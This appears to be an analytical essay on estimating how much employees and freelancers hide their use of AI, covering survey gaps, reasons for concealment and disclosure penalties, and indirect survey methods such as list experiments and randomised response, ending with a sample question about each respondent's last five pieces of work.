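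Allen adds a third survey, of business executives, which weights each firm by its number of employees. By that measure, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both figures are higher than the 41% of workers who reported using generative AI themselves. Allen concludes that AI use without management's knowledge or approval is unlikely to be a major cause of the differences between the surveys, though it may still be a serious problem for organisations. Allen also notes that leaders can feel pressure to say their firm uses AI, so the executives' figures may be somewhat too high.

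Another part of the gap comes from the wording of the firm survey. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A firm that used it only to write advertisements or keep its accounts could correctly answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. Nearly all of that rise must come from the new question, because firms had not suddenly taken up AI in between.

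The St. Louis Fed economists also predicted how many American firms would report using AI if asked about any purpose, not just production. A European survey asks about both, and the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, so the economists predicted from the European pattern that 34% would report using it for any purpose. When the new question was asked, only half that share did. The same method would have predicted 45% by October 2025, which makes the shortfall larger.

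The economists attribute the rest of the difference to other features of the surveys. The European survey lists eight specific AI technologies, which may remind firms of uses that a single general question misses. Two special editions of the American survey with more detailed questions also found higher adoption. The economists conclude that the gap is mostly due to measurement. This seems well supported by the effects of the new wording and of firm size, but the failed prediction means that they haven't explained the whole gap.

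Even if the gap were measured perfectly, it would be a poor estimate of secret use. Staff at a small company might all use chatbots with the owner's permission, while the owner tells the Census Bureau that the business has not adopted AI. The gap would include these workers although they have concealed nothing. It would also miss every worker who conceals AI use at a firm that has adopted AI. The example firm would truthfully report in any survey that it uses AI, so its unlogged outputs would not affect the comparison.

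### From a share of people to a share of outputs

Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 400 of the example firm's 1,000 employees conceal AI use, which is within the range of published results. For simplicity, assume that employees concealed all 1,000 unlogged outputs, ignoring those they made openly but didn't record. The 400 then hide an average of 2.5 outputs each per month. The hidden share is a third, since 1,000 of the firm's 3,000 AI outputs are hidden. It is not the 40% of employees who conceal AI use, or the 10% of the firm's 10,000 pieces of work that the hidden outputs make up.

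In general, let *p* be the share of employees who hide AI outputs, *k* the average number that each of them hides in a month, and *m* the number of logged AI outputs per employee across the whole firm. Then:

*h* = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + *m*)

In the example, *p* is 0.4, *k* is 2.5 and *m* is 2, so *h* is 1 ÷ 3. Surveys of the kind described above estimate *p*. The firm can read *m* from its log, but it has no information about *k*, which strongly affects the result. The next table keeps *p* at 0.4 and changes only *k*. As before, it assumes that colleagues happen to review 30% of the hidden outputs.

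| Outputs hidden per concealing employee per month | Hidden outputs | Share of all work | Hidden share | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 1% | 4.8% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 400 | 4% | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 10% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 40% | 66.7% | 46.7% |

The survey result is the same in the top and bottom rows, but the reported 80% is nearly right in the top row and badly wrong in the bottom one. In the top row, people hide one AI output every four months, and they would all count in a survey that asks whether someone has ever avoided revealing AI use. In the bottom row, people secretly use AI in everything they produce, assuming they finish ten pieces a month like the average employee.

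Data on how often people use AI suggest that *k* varies greatly from person to person. In the Melbourne study, 17% of workers used AI daily and 14% weekly, while 30% used it only every few months or a few times a year. These infrequent users make up about two fifths of AI users but probably produce only a small part of the work done with AI. The worker survey in Allen's note shows a similar spread in the US, where 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

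Gillespie and colleagues found that how often someone uses AI strongly predicts inappropriate or complacent use, a category that includes concealment. This is a reason to doubt that the typical concealer hides very little, though the link may exist partly because frequent users have had more chances to conceal something at least once. If they also conceal more of what they make, a modest share of people could account for a large share of the hidden outputs.

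A minority of the concealers may then account for most of the total. Suppose that 300 of the firm's 400 concealers hide one output a month each and the other 100 hide seven. Together they still hide 1,000 outputs, but a quarter of them hide 70% of those. If the firm questions a random 100 of its employees, it can expect to reach 30 of the light concealers and ten of the heavy ones. By chance it could easily reach seven or 13 heavy ones instead. Its estimate of the share of people who conceal AI use would then be 37% or 43% instead of 40%, but its estimate of the hidden outputs would be 790 or 1,210 instead of 1,000.

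The number of concealers can also fall while the number of hidden outputs rises. Suppose the share of concealers in the firm fell as it did in WalkMe's survey, taking their number from 487 to 325. If each concealer used to hide 2.5 outputs a month and now hides four, because AI tools can do more of their work, hidden outputs have risen from about 1,220 a month to 1,300. Whether the hidden share of outputs has also risen would depend on how many outputs staff now log.

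A firm that runs its own survey could ask about outputs directly, for instance by asking each respondent how many of the last five pieces of work they finished had material contributions from AI, and how many of those they had logged. Recent pieces are easier to remember than a month's total. The firm would have to give more weight to answers from people who finish more work, because five pieces are half a month's output for the average employee and perhaps two days' output for someone who answers customers' emails. It could then estimate *h* without guessing *k*, provided that people who have kept their AI use from their employer will admit it in the employer's survey.

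## Why workers do not tell employers or clients

Workers' reasons for not disclosing AI use affect both which outputs are missing from the log and r_U, the share of unlogged outputs that someone happens to review. An employee who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of spell-checker probably leaves out routine emails, which few colleagues would have read anyway. An employee who fears for her job may leave out a long report that her manager reads closely.

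### What freelancers tell their clients

Freelancers must decide whether to disclose AI use to each new client, usually without an employer's rules. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100. They also asked 145 clients matching questions, collected those clients' AI policies, and had a further 100 freelancers interpret the policies.

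The interviewees described five approaches:

| What the freelancer does | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Discloses AI use only if the client asks | 16 (39%) |
| Discloses it with reassurances, for example that AI only helped with brainstorming | 9 (22%) |
| Decides case by case | 8 (20%) |
| Discloses it openly from the start | 5 (12%) |
| Does not disclose it | 3 (7%) |

Most of the interviewees who stayed silent did so because they thought raising the subject was unnecessary or even awkward, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. This reason is easier to give an interviewer than fear, so fear may be more common than the interviews suggest.

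Many freelancers also assume that the client already knows. In the surveys, 63.5% of workers believed that clients could recognise AI use most of the time from the work alone. Clients rated their own ability at 3.1 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about half the time. One interviewee, who also teaches and can tell when their students use AI, took it as "a silent 'yes'" when a client did not mention AI use. But a client who has not noticed it will not mention it either. A freelancer can therefore leave a client uninformed without feeling that they have concealed anything.

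Only 8.6% of the surveyed workers would disclose their AI use without being asked, while 25.9% of clients expected them to. Among workers, 53.8% saw no need to disclose at all, compared with 40.7% of clients. These last two figures are only loosely comparable, because the workers' answer read "No, I would not disclose at all", while the clients' answer said that they didn't mind either way. The workers' figure is also far higher than the 7% of interviewees who did not disclose. Interviewees could say that it depends on the job, but the questionnaire had no such option.

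Some freelancers hide AI use that their clients would have accepted. About 78% of clients allowed it, while 66% of workers believed it was allowed. A gap of this size could be due to chance.

Written policies did not remove the confusion. Each of the 100 freelancers in the last survey read five client policies, ranging from a ban on AI to permission to automate the whole job. When a policy allowed AI for minor or major tasks, about half of the workers thought they had to volunteer that they had used it, but most clients with those policies considered this unnecessary. Clients who banned AI expected workers to report any violation, but workers often read the ban as a reason to say nothing, since disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule. Some bans were also unclear because they still allowed AI for drafting or administrative tasks.

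Workers said they would be more open under policies that encouraged AI. However, most of the difference was between a ban and any kind of permission. Workers could also answer that the question did not apply because they would not use AI, so part of the apparent silence under a ban may come from workers who would obey it. The Melbourne comparison of employers with and without bans has a similar weakness.

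### What disclosure costs

Workers who fear disclosing their AI use have some grounds for it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants to see how people react when someone reveals AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use 18% less, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked the result.

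*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) compares how workers expect to be judged for using AI with how others actually judge them. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four experiments. In one, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone how they had done the task. In another, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from a colleague or no help.

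The penalty had limits in the other two experiments. In one, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, and their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the final experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI. The participants knew nothing else about the people they judged, and Reif suggests that the effect may be weaker between colleagues who know each other.

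Workers in a paid field experiment followed AI advice less often when an evaluator could see them doing so. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. When the evaluator could see only accuracy, workers changed their answers to match the AI's in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they did this, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog later had some of the workers rate each other. These workers penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

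These workers could not hide their reliance on AI, so they could avoid a bad impression only by using it less. A worker who writes reports at home can use AI as much as before without telling anyone.

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The reduction was larger for women and older workers. Butler and colleagues describe the same experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, and report an overall effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

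In their own experiment at Microsoft, where nearly every reviewer used AI, Butler and colleagues found that disclosing AI use was associated with a statistically insignificant drop of 0.07 standard deviations in the author's perceived competence. The study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the one in China, at least for disclosures as inconspicuous as the one tested. The engineers also said they were comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing that they used AI to write code, rating their comfort at about 6 on a seven-point scale, on average.

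Schilke and Reimann found that even evaluators who were familiar with AI trusted people less after a disclosure, which suggests that the penalty may not disappear as more people use AI. However, their experiments measured trust, and many involved work such as grading or design, where people may care more that a human did it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it, and that several attempts to reduce this effect failed. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised using AI to write code or organise schedules much less than using it for social tasks.

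Results for other forms of writing are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites studies that found a disclosure penalty in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and concluded that not every disclosure reduces trust. Disclosure can even increase trust if readers are already suspicious. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about the text's origin when there was no disclosure, and trusted the text more when there was one.

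Workers also risk losing trust by staying silent. Schilke and Reimann say in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that trust fell most when other people uncovered the AI use. Suppose a worker would lose twice as much trust by being found out as by disclosing. If she cares only about trust, she does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. The freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly. They knew that a client might end the contract or demand a refund, but considered this unlikely, and none described a direct conflict with a client over AI.

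One such discovery involved the Australian government. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had received for a review of the country's welfare compliance system. After the employment department published the report that summer, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI model, which the original had not mentioned. According to that version, the model ran on the department's own systems, so some officials may have known that the consultants had access to it. People at both Deloitte and the department had presumably read the report before publication, but an outsider who knew the field exposed the invented sources.

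### Which work each reason hides

These studies did not track whether anyone reviewed work done with undisclosed AI use. Workers' reasons for not disclosing it still give some indication, because each reason is likely to apply to a particular kind of work.

Workers who see AI as an ordinary tool leave mostly routine work undisclosed. Hwang and colleagues found that both freelancers and clients considered proofreading, summarising and grammar checks minor. Academics may take a similar view, since a survey of 777 researchers, cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, lists the normalisation of AI as a possible reason for not disclosing it. Much of this work involves too little AI to count as an AI output, so leaving it out of the log does not affect coverage. Emails and minutes that a chatbot drafted in full do count, and usually no second person reads them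 before they are sent.

When the rules are unclear, workers and clients can disagree about much more substantial work. The freelancers considered drafting emails a minor use of AI, but clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Many workers considered brainstorming minor, while clients considered it major. The two groups also disagreed about data analysis, which clients considered major if it was central to the person's job. A worker could therefore follow a rule to report "major" uses and still leave out an analysis the client would want to know about. Someone will probably read that analysis before relying on it, but an email may well go to a customer without anyone reading it first.

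Rules on AI use often don't cover disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% made this optional and 46.6% gave no guidance.

People who fear being judged have most reason to hide AI use in work that others treat as a measure of their ability. Hwang and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people hid AI use more often in tasks that were sensitive, had high stakes or served to assess them. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent worried that admitting AI had written most of the code would discount their own contribution, and another would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Managers are likely to read such work because they use it to judge the person who made it, and their check is then an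 incidental review. The same fear may also lead people to hide AI use in personal messages, such as an apology to a client, which nobody else is likely to see before they are sent.

A worker who fears for her job has a particular reason to hide tasks that AI does almost entirely by itself, since they are the best evidence that she could be replaced. She may also fear for her pay. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reduce compensation for workers who use AI. Tasks that AI can do alone tend to be repetitive and numerous, so a reviewer may look at only a few of them, and the worker may have read the output no more carefully than the reviewer did.

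Workers who conceal AI use to keep an advantage probably hide the most outputs per person, which raises *k*, the average number of outputs hidden per concealing worker. Freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that they needed AI to complete more jobs and keep up with competitors, including people overseas who charged half as much. One would treat a request for 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday as "a clear green light for AI". A client who sets that deadline is unlikely to check all 500.

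The mix of reasons also affects what a firm can gain by encouraging disclosure. Suppose 700 of the example firm's 1,000 unlogged outputs are routine pieces that staff saw no reason to record, and colleagues review 15% of them. The other 300 are reports and analyses that staff hide out of fear, and colleagues review 65% of those. That makes 300 reviewed outputs, as before.

| | Now | If staff log 500 routine pieces | If staff log all 300 feared pieces |
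|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden share | 33.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Share of unlogged outputs reviewed | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| Reported coverage | 80.0% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| True coverage | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Under these assumptions, a clear instruction to log routine work would remove most of the error in the coverage figure, even if nobody became less afraid. It would not reveal the reports and analyses, where an undetected mistake could do the most harm. The firm would also have to change its estimate of r_U, because the remaining unlogged outputs would be a different kind of work.

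### What raises disclosure

The simplest measure is to ask workers whether they used AI. The largest group of freelancers in the interviews said they disclosed AI use when a client asked, but Hwang and colleagues did not test whether they answered honestly. Open-source software records provide some evidence of what people do in practice. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the public records of 19 projects for statements that AI had been involved. In eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use, the median share of pull requests with a disclosure was 4.56% in 2026. In eleven quantum computing projects, only three of which ask, the median was 0.43%.

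Asking for disclosure could explain this tenfold difference, but the two groups of projects may also differ in how much AI their contributors use. A single person can also distort such figures. In one project, one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 code changes that carried a disclosure. Even where every project asked, fewer than 5% of pull requests in the median project disclosed AI use, which seems low given how common AI coding tools have become.

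Disclosure may increase more when tools add it automatically. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analysed 13,617 code changes whose descriptions mentioned AI and found that 31% explicitly credited it with generating or assisting the work. The best predictor of explicit credit was which AI tool the developer had used. Default settings could explain this. Butler and colleagues note that Claude Code and other coding agents are now listed as co-authors unless the developer changes the setting. But developers may also choose tools partly by how open they want to be about using AI, so an experiment that switched the default on and off would give stronger evidence of the default's effect.

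Less evidence supports changing a workplace's rules or culture. Freelancers who had seen explicit AI policies before were better at working out what new policies required, which suggests that clear rules help people who are willing to follow them. Hwang and colleagues recommend that policies give examples of what to disclose and require more detail when AI does more of the work. They also propose "safe harbors" that let workers admit AI use without punishment. They did not test any of these proposals in their study.

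Schilke and Reimann suggest making AI use a normal and accepted part of work. This fits the Microsoft survey, in which engineers reported being comfortable with disclosure, but the survey cannot show whether acceptance made them comfortable or whether they disclose more. Schilke and Reimann also suggest that a strict disclosure rule could work if employers enforce it with AI detectors, because people fear exposure. But the threat of detection may also lead people to disguise their AI use, as it may have done among the warned writers in the experiment described earlier.

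Almog tested one way of easing workers' concerns. In a third version of the image task, workers learned that the evaluator knew they had all been carefully selected and had good records on the platform. They still relied on AI less than workers whose use was private. A firm that starts recording all AI use automatically should therefore expect some staff to use AI less, even if it assures them that it trusts their work.

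## Survey methods for questions people answer untruthfully

A survey about undisclosed AI use asks people to reveal something they have kept secret. If some still don't admit it, the survey underestimates both *p*, the share of employees who hide AI outputs, and the hidden share. Researchers who study cheating, drug use and tax evasion have long had the same problem and have developed indirect questions that let people answer truthfully without revealing their own behavior. These methods usually need many more respondents than a direct question, which is a serious difficulty for a firm of 1,000 people.

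### Why anonymous surveys can undercount

Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, reviewed studies that checked people's answers against records of their own behavior. Self-reports of cheating, social security fraud and business tax evasion could be more than 50% below the true figure. Poor memory is unlikely to explain this, because people who had done something undesirable denied it far more often than innocent people claimed to have done it. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax said they had not.

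People may misreport because they fear punishment, care what others think, or want to think well of themselves. Anonymity helps only with the first two, and only if people believe in it. They have some reason to doubt it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of the US population, and a staff survey that asks for department, age and length of service could similarly identify many employees. Repeated promises of anonymity can also make people more guarded, because they make the question seem dangerous.

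Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when four conditions hold. They have someone in mind who might judge the answer, think that person could learn what they said, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. An employee who fears for her job could easily meet all four conditions in her employer's own survey. A freelancer who considers a chatbot too ordinary to mention expects no bad consequences and will probably answer truthfully. A direct question is therefore likely to uncover a larger share of routine AI-assisted emails than of AI-assisted reports that people hide out of fear.

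The number of people who admit in a survey that they used AI doesn't measure how many others used it and denied it. This limits what can be concluded from *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), in which more than a quarter of the surveyed students admitted cheating with AI-generated code. The study concludes that students are not shy about admitting this in anonymous surveys, but only one of the 15 offered an interview accepted, which suggests they were more reluctant to talk in person.

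### Asking about other people

People have less to lose by saying that their classmates or colleagues use AI than by saying that they use it themselves. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said that they used AI, but the figure they gave for their peers was about 90%. According to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other students was four to five days.

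According to the University of Chicago, the respondents belong to the same population as their peers, so the two averages should estimate the same number. The researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap between the averages, and these students mostly pointed to shame and the fear of looking incompetent. Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, though he acknowledges that he had no record of what students did on their computers.

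However, students may overestimate how much others use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate their peers' heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex. They can see ChatGPT on the laptops around them but don't notice classmates who work without it. The second survey cannot settle whether students overestimate AI use, because those who explained the gap were also guessing about other people. One of them thought that only a small portion of students relied on AI for coursework and that this led some to assume most did.

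The wording may also explain part of the gap. The Hechinger Report says that 90% of respondents believed the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student does use it, and all of the respondents could correctly say so. The wording is less likely to explain the difference in frequency, because a typical student's weekly use should be near the middle of what students report about themselves. That difference could still come from students overestimating how often others use AI. The safest reading is that the true share of students who use AI lies between the two figures, provided that students understate their own use and do not underestimate that of others.

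At work, both errors could go in the opposite direction. Imas notes that employees whose employer encourages AI may exaggerate their own use. Colleagues may also underestimate undisclosed use because people try to hide it. Bursztyn and colleagues advise asking about a clearly defined group that the respondent knows well. A firm might therefore get a useful answer by asking employees about their own team of six, but probably not by asking about "people at this company".

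### List experiments

A *list experiment* conceals each person's answer in a count. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives one group a short list of harmless statements. The other group gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, without saying which.

Suppose the example firm's short list is "I have worked here for more than five years", "I travelled for work last month" and "I had a meeting before ten o'clock yesterday". The long list adds "Last month I finished a piece of work with AI and did not log it". If the average count is 1.5 on the short list and 1.9 on the long one, the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement, so the firm estimates that it is true of 40% of employees:

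Estimated share = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022), in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, name the assumptions behind this subtraction. People must be assigned to the groups at random, the sensitive statement must not change how they answer the other statements, and they must count the sensitive statement honestly.

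The last assumption fails most easily at the ends of the scale. An employee for whom all four statements are true would reveal her AI use by answering "four", so she may say "three". This is a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* can occur when only the sensitive statement is true of an employee, who may worry that even answering "one" will look suspicious. If the three harmless statements are unrelated and each is true of half the staff, all three will be true of one employee in eight, and none will be true of another one in eight. If every concealer in these two groups leaves out the sensitive statement, the estimate falls from 40% to 30%. Researchers can make both groups smaller by choosing harmless statements that are seldom all true or all false of the same person, such as "I usually work from home" and "I usually work in the office".

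Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment to study cheating with AI among students, and their estimate was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. Many students may well have lied in answer to the direct question. But a list experiment can also give too high a figure if people answer carelessly. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, show what happens when a share *c* of each group picks a count at random. If the true share is *s*, the subtraction then gives, on average:

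*s* + *c* × (1 − 2*s*) ÷ 2

If 10% of people have done something and 20% of respondents answer at random, the list experiment will give an estimate of 18%. Carelessness pulls every estimate towards 50%, so it inflates the figure most when the behaviour is rare. Nearly half the respondents would have to answer carelessly to turn a true 10% into almost 30%, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, but it could explain some of it. An and Liu also tested list experiments from five published articles and found that the data violated the method's basic assumptions in most of the applications.

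A higher estimate may therefore be less accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with records of what each respondent had done, one on voter turnout and one on tax evasion by Ugandan businesses. In both, the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. In Uganda, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion from the list experiment were false, compared with 5% of those from direct questions, apparently because respondents misunderstood the task.

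### The price in precision

Even when everyone answers honestly, a list experiment gives a less precise estimate, because it has to detect one statement among the natural variation in the others. With three unrelated statements that are each true of half the respondents, the counts have a variance of 0.75. If the variance is the same in both groups and each group has 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error is:

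1.96 × √(0.75 ÷ 1,000 + 0.75 ÷ 1,000) = 7.6 percentage points

If the same 2,000 people answer a direct question and 30% say yes, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 2,000) = 2.0 percentage points

A list experiment would need about 28,600 respondents to match this, and slightly more in practice because the added statement makes the counts on the long list vary more.

Whether the loss of precision is worthwhile depends on how much people lie. With these 2,000 respondents, a list experiment should come closer to the truth than a direct question only if false denials bias the direct answer by more than about 3.7 points. With 1,000, the threshold is about 5.3 points. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias in direct answers was typically below 10 points and close to zero on some topics. They conclude that direct questions are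 far more accurate at the usual sample sizes, even if list experiments are free of bias.

Researchers can recover some of the precision with a *double list experiment*, in which everyone answers two lists. The sensitive statement appears in the first list for half of the respondents and in the second for the other half, so every respondent provides information about it. With two unrelated lists, the margin of error for 2,000 people shrinks from 7.6 to 5.4 points. It shrinks further if people with a high count on one list tend to have a high count on the other. Aksoy and colleagues used this design with lists built to be related in this way, and found that Americans understated negative views of transgender people at work by 6 to 7 points.

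*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes asking the direct question as well. Researchers can then believe everyone who admits the behaviour and use the lists only to estimate how many of the others are concealing it. This assumes that nobody admits to something they haven't done, which seems reasonable for unlogged AI use.

### Randomised response

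In *randomised response*, chance decides whether a person answers the question at all. In a simple version, each employee privately flips a coin. Those who get heads truthfully answer the question "Did you finish a piece of work with AI last month without logging it?" Those who get tails say "yes" whatever the truth is. A "yes" therefore reveals nothing about the person who gives it, but the firm can still work out the total:

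Share who say yes = ½ + ½ × true share

True share = 2 × share who say yes − 1

Suppose 400 of the example firm's 1,000 employees have done this. About 500 get tails and say "yes". Of the 500 who get heads, about 200 also say "yes", which makes 700 in all. The estimate is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 40%.

The method requires people whose coin lands tails to say "yes" to something embarrassing, and some may refuse. If 50 of the 500 employees with tails say "no" instead, the firm counts 650 "yes" answers and estimates 30%. Refusals by one in ten of these employees therefore lower the estimate by a quarter. Bursztyn and colleagues note that such refusals can even produce a negative estimate.

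Some of this disobedience can be measured. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) describes a design in which two groups have different chances of having to say "yes". Suppose that chance is 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, and that 60% of the first group and 45% of the second say "yes". The difference in chance affects only the answers of honest people with nothing to admit. Lowering the chance by 25 points lowered the share of "yes" answers by 15 points, so these people make up 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, of the staff. In the first group, half of them had to say "yes", which accounts for 30% of the group and leaves another 30% who said "yes" because it was true. The remaining 10% of staff said "no" regardless of the instructions. Some of them may have unlogged AI work to hide and others may not, so the true share is between 30%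 and 40%, compared with the 20% that the simple formula would have given for the first group.

The *crosswise* version removes the forced "yes". It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different, so neither reply looks like a confession. Researchers can use the known frequency of birthdays to calculate the share of people whose answer to the sensitive question is "yes", but the instructions are harder to follow. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* includes this version among the methods that researchers use with athletes.

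Randomised response is more precise than a list experiment, as the following margins of error show. These margins hold if the true share is 30%, everyone follows the instructions and all list counts have a variance of 0.75.

| Method | 1,000 respondents | 2,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.8 points | ±2.0 points |
| Randomised response with a coin | ±5.9 points | ±4.2 points |
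| Double list experiment, unrelated lists | ±7.6 points | ±5.4 points |
| List experiment | ±10.7 points | ±7.6 points |

Evidence on the accuracy of randomised response is mixed. A meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average. But in studies that checked answers against records, the estimates were often far from the truth. The procedure may alarm people who would not otherwise have found the question sensitive. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, fewer than 23% of participants trusted randomised response to protect their anonymity completely, although more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions. Aksoy and colleagues chose list experiments partly for this reason and partly because a coin flip is hard to organise in an online survey.

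### What student results can show about employees

No published list experiment or randomised-response survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure AI use among employees. Studies of employees still rely on ordinary questionnaires. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, for example, surveyed 564 people in consulting and professional services in Türkiye with an anonymous online form in spring 2026. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) used indirect questions with 214 university teachers, but accepted only teachers who had already used generative AI for work, so it cannot show how common such use is. The nearest result comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which studied paid participants in online research. It estimated AI use at 14.2% with a list experiment and 11.3% with a direct question, a difference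 that was not statistically significant.

The student studies make it plausible that people underreport AI use even when nobody can identify them. Some of the reported motives also exist at work. Students feared that others would consider them lazy or incompetent, and the freelancers in Almog's image task gave up some accuracy to avoid a similar impression.

The size of the effect may differ between students and employees. A student who hands in an AI-written essay may have broken a rule that carries a severe penalty, and the essay was supposed to show what the student could do alone. An employer usually wants a good report and may have paid for the AI tool that helped to write it. Employees also have different things to conceal at different firms. Where a firm encourages AI, staff may be happy to say that they use it but reluctant to admit that they don't log it, and a study that asked only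 about AI use would miss that reluctance.

Multiplying employee survey results by the threefold ratio from a student study would be a mistake. In the Melbourne study, 42% of employees who use AI said they had avoided revealing it at least sometimes, and tripling that gives an impossible 126%. Even among students, the gap between answers and the truth is uncertain, because none of these studies had records to check the answers against.

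### A question about the last five pieces of work

An employer needs to know about outputs, so asking employees whether they have ever hidden AI use is of little help with any survey method. A list experiment could include a statement about outputs, such as "AI produced a material part of the last piece of work I finished, and I did not log it". In the example firm, a tenth of the work is unlogged AI output, so this would be true of about 10% of employees if everyone finishes the same number of pieces. But even if all 1,000 employees took part, the margin of error would be almost 11 points, so the firm could not tell 10% from zero. With 20,000 respondents, the margin would be 2.4 points, and a list experiment would be worth considering.

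A smaller employer will usually do better with a direct question that is easy to answer honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest a short introduction, preferably of fewer than 25 words, which presents different kinds of behaviour as normal and avoids moral terms such as "responsible". It can also mention an outside cause, such as lack of time. The evidence that this helps is mixed, but it costs nothing in precision. A firm could ask:

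> People use AI tools to different degrees, and in a busy month not everyone records every use. Please think of the last five pieces of work you finished as the main author.
>
> 1. In how many of the five did an AI tool produce a material part?
> 2. How many of those did you enter in the AI log?
> 3. Of those you did not enter, how many did a colleague check before they went out?
> 4. About how many pieces of work do you finish in a month?

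The form should give the firm's own definitions of "material part" and "check", each with an example. Asking people only about work for which they were the main author prevents two people from counting the same report. An outside organisation should collect the answers and give the firm only the totals. The form should not ask for details that could identify someone in a small department.

If all 1,000 employees answer truthfully and each finishes ten pieces a month, they will describe 5,000 pieces of work. About 1,000 of these will be logged AI outputs and 500 will be unlogged AI outputs, so the hidden share is 500 ÷ 1,500, or a third. Colleagues will have checked about 150 of the 500 unlogged outputs, which gives an r_U of 30%. When people finish different amounts of work, the firm can use the last question to weight their answers.

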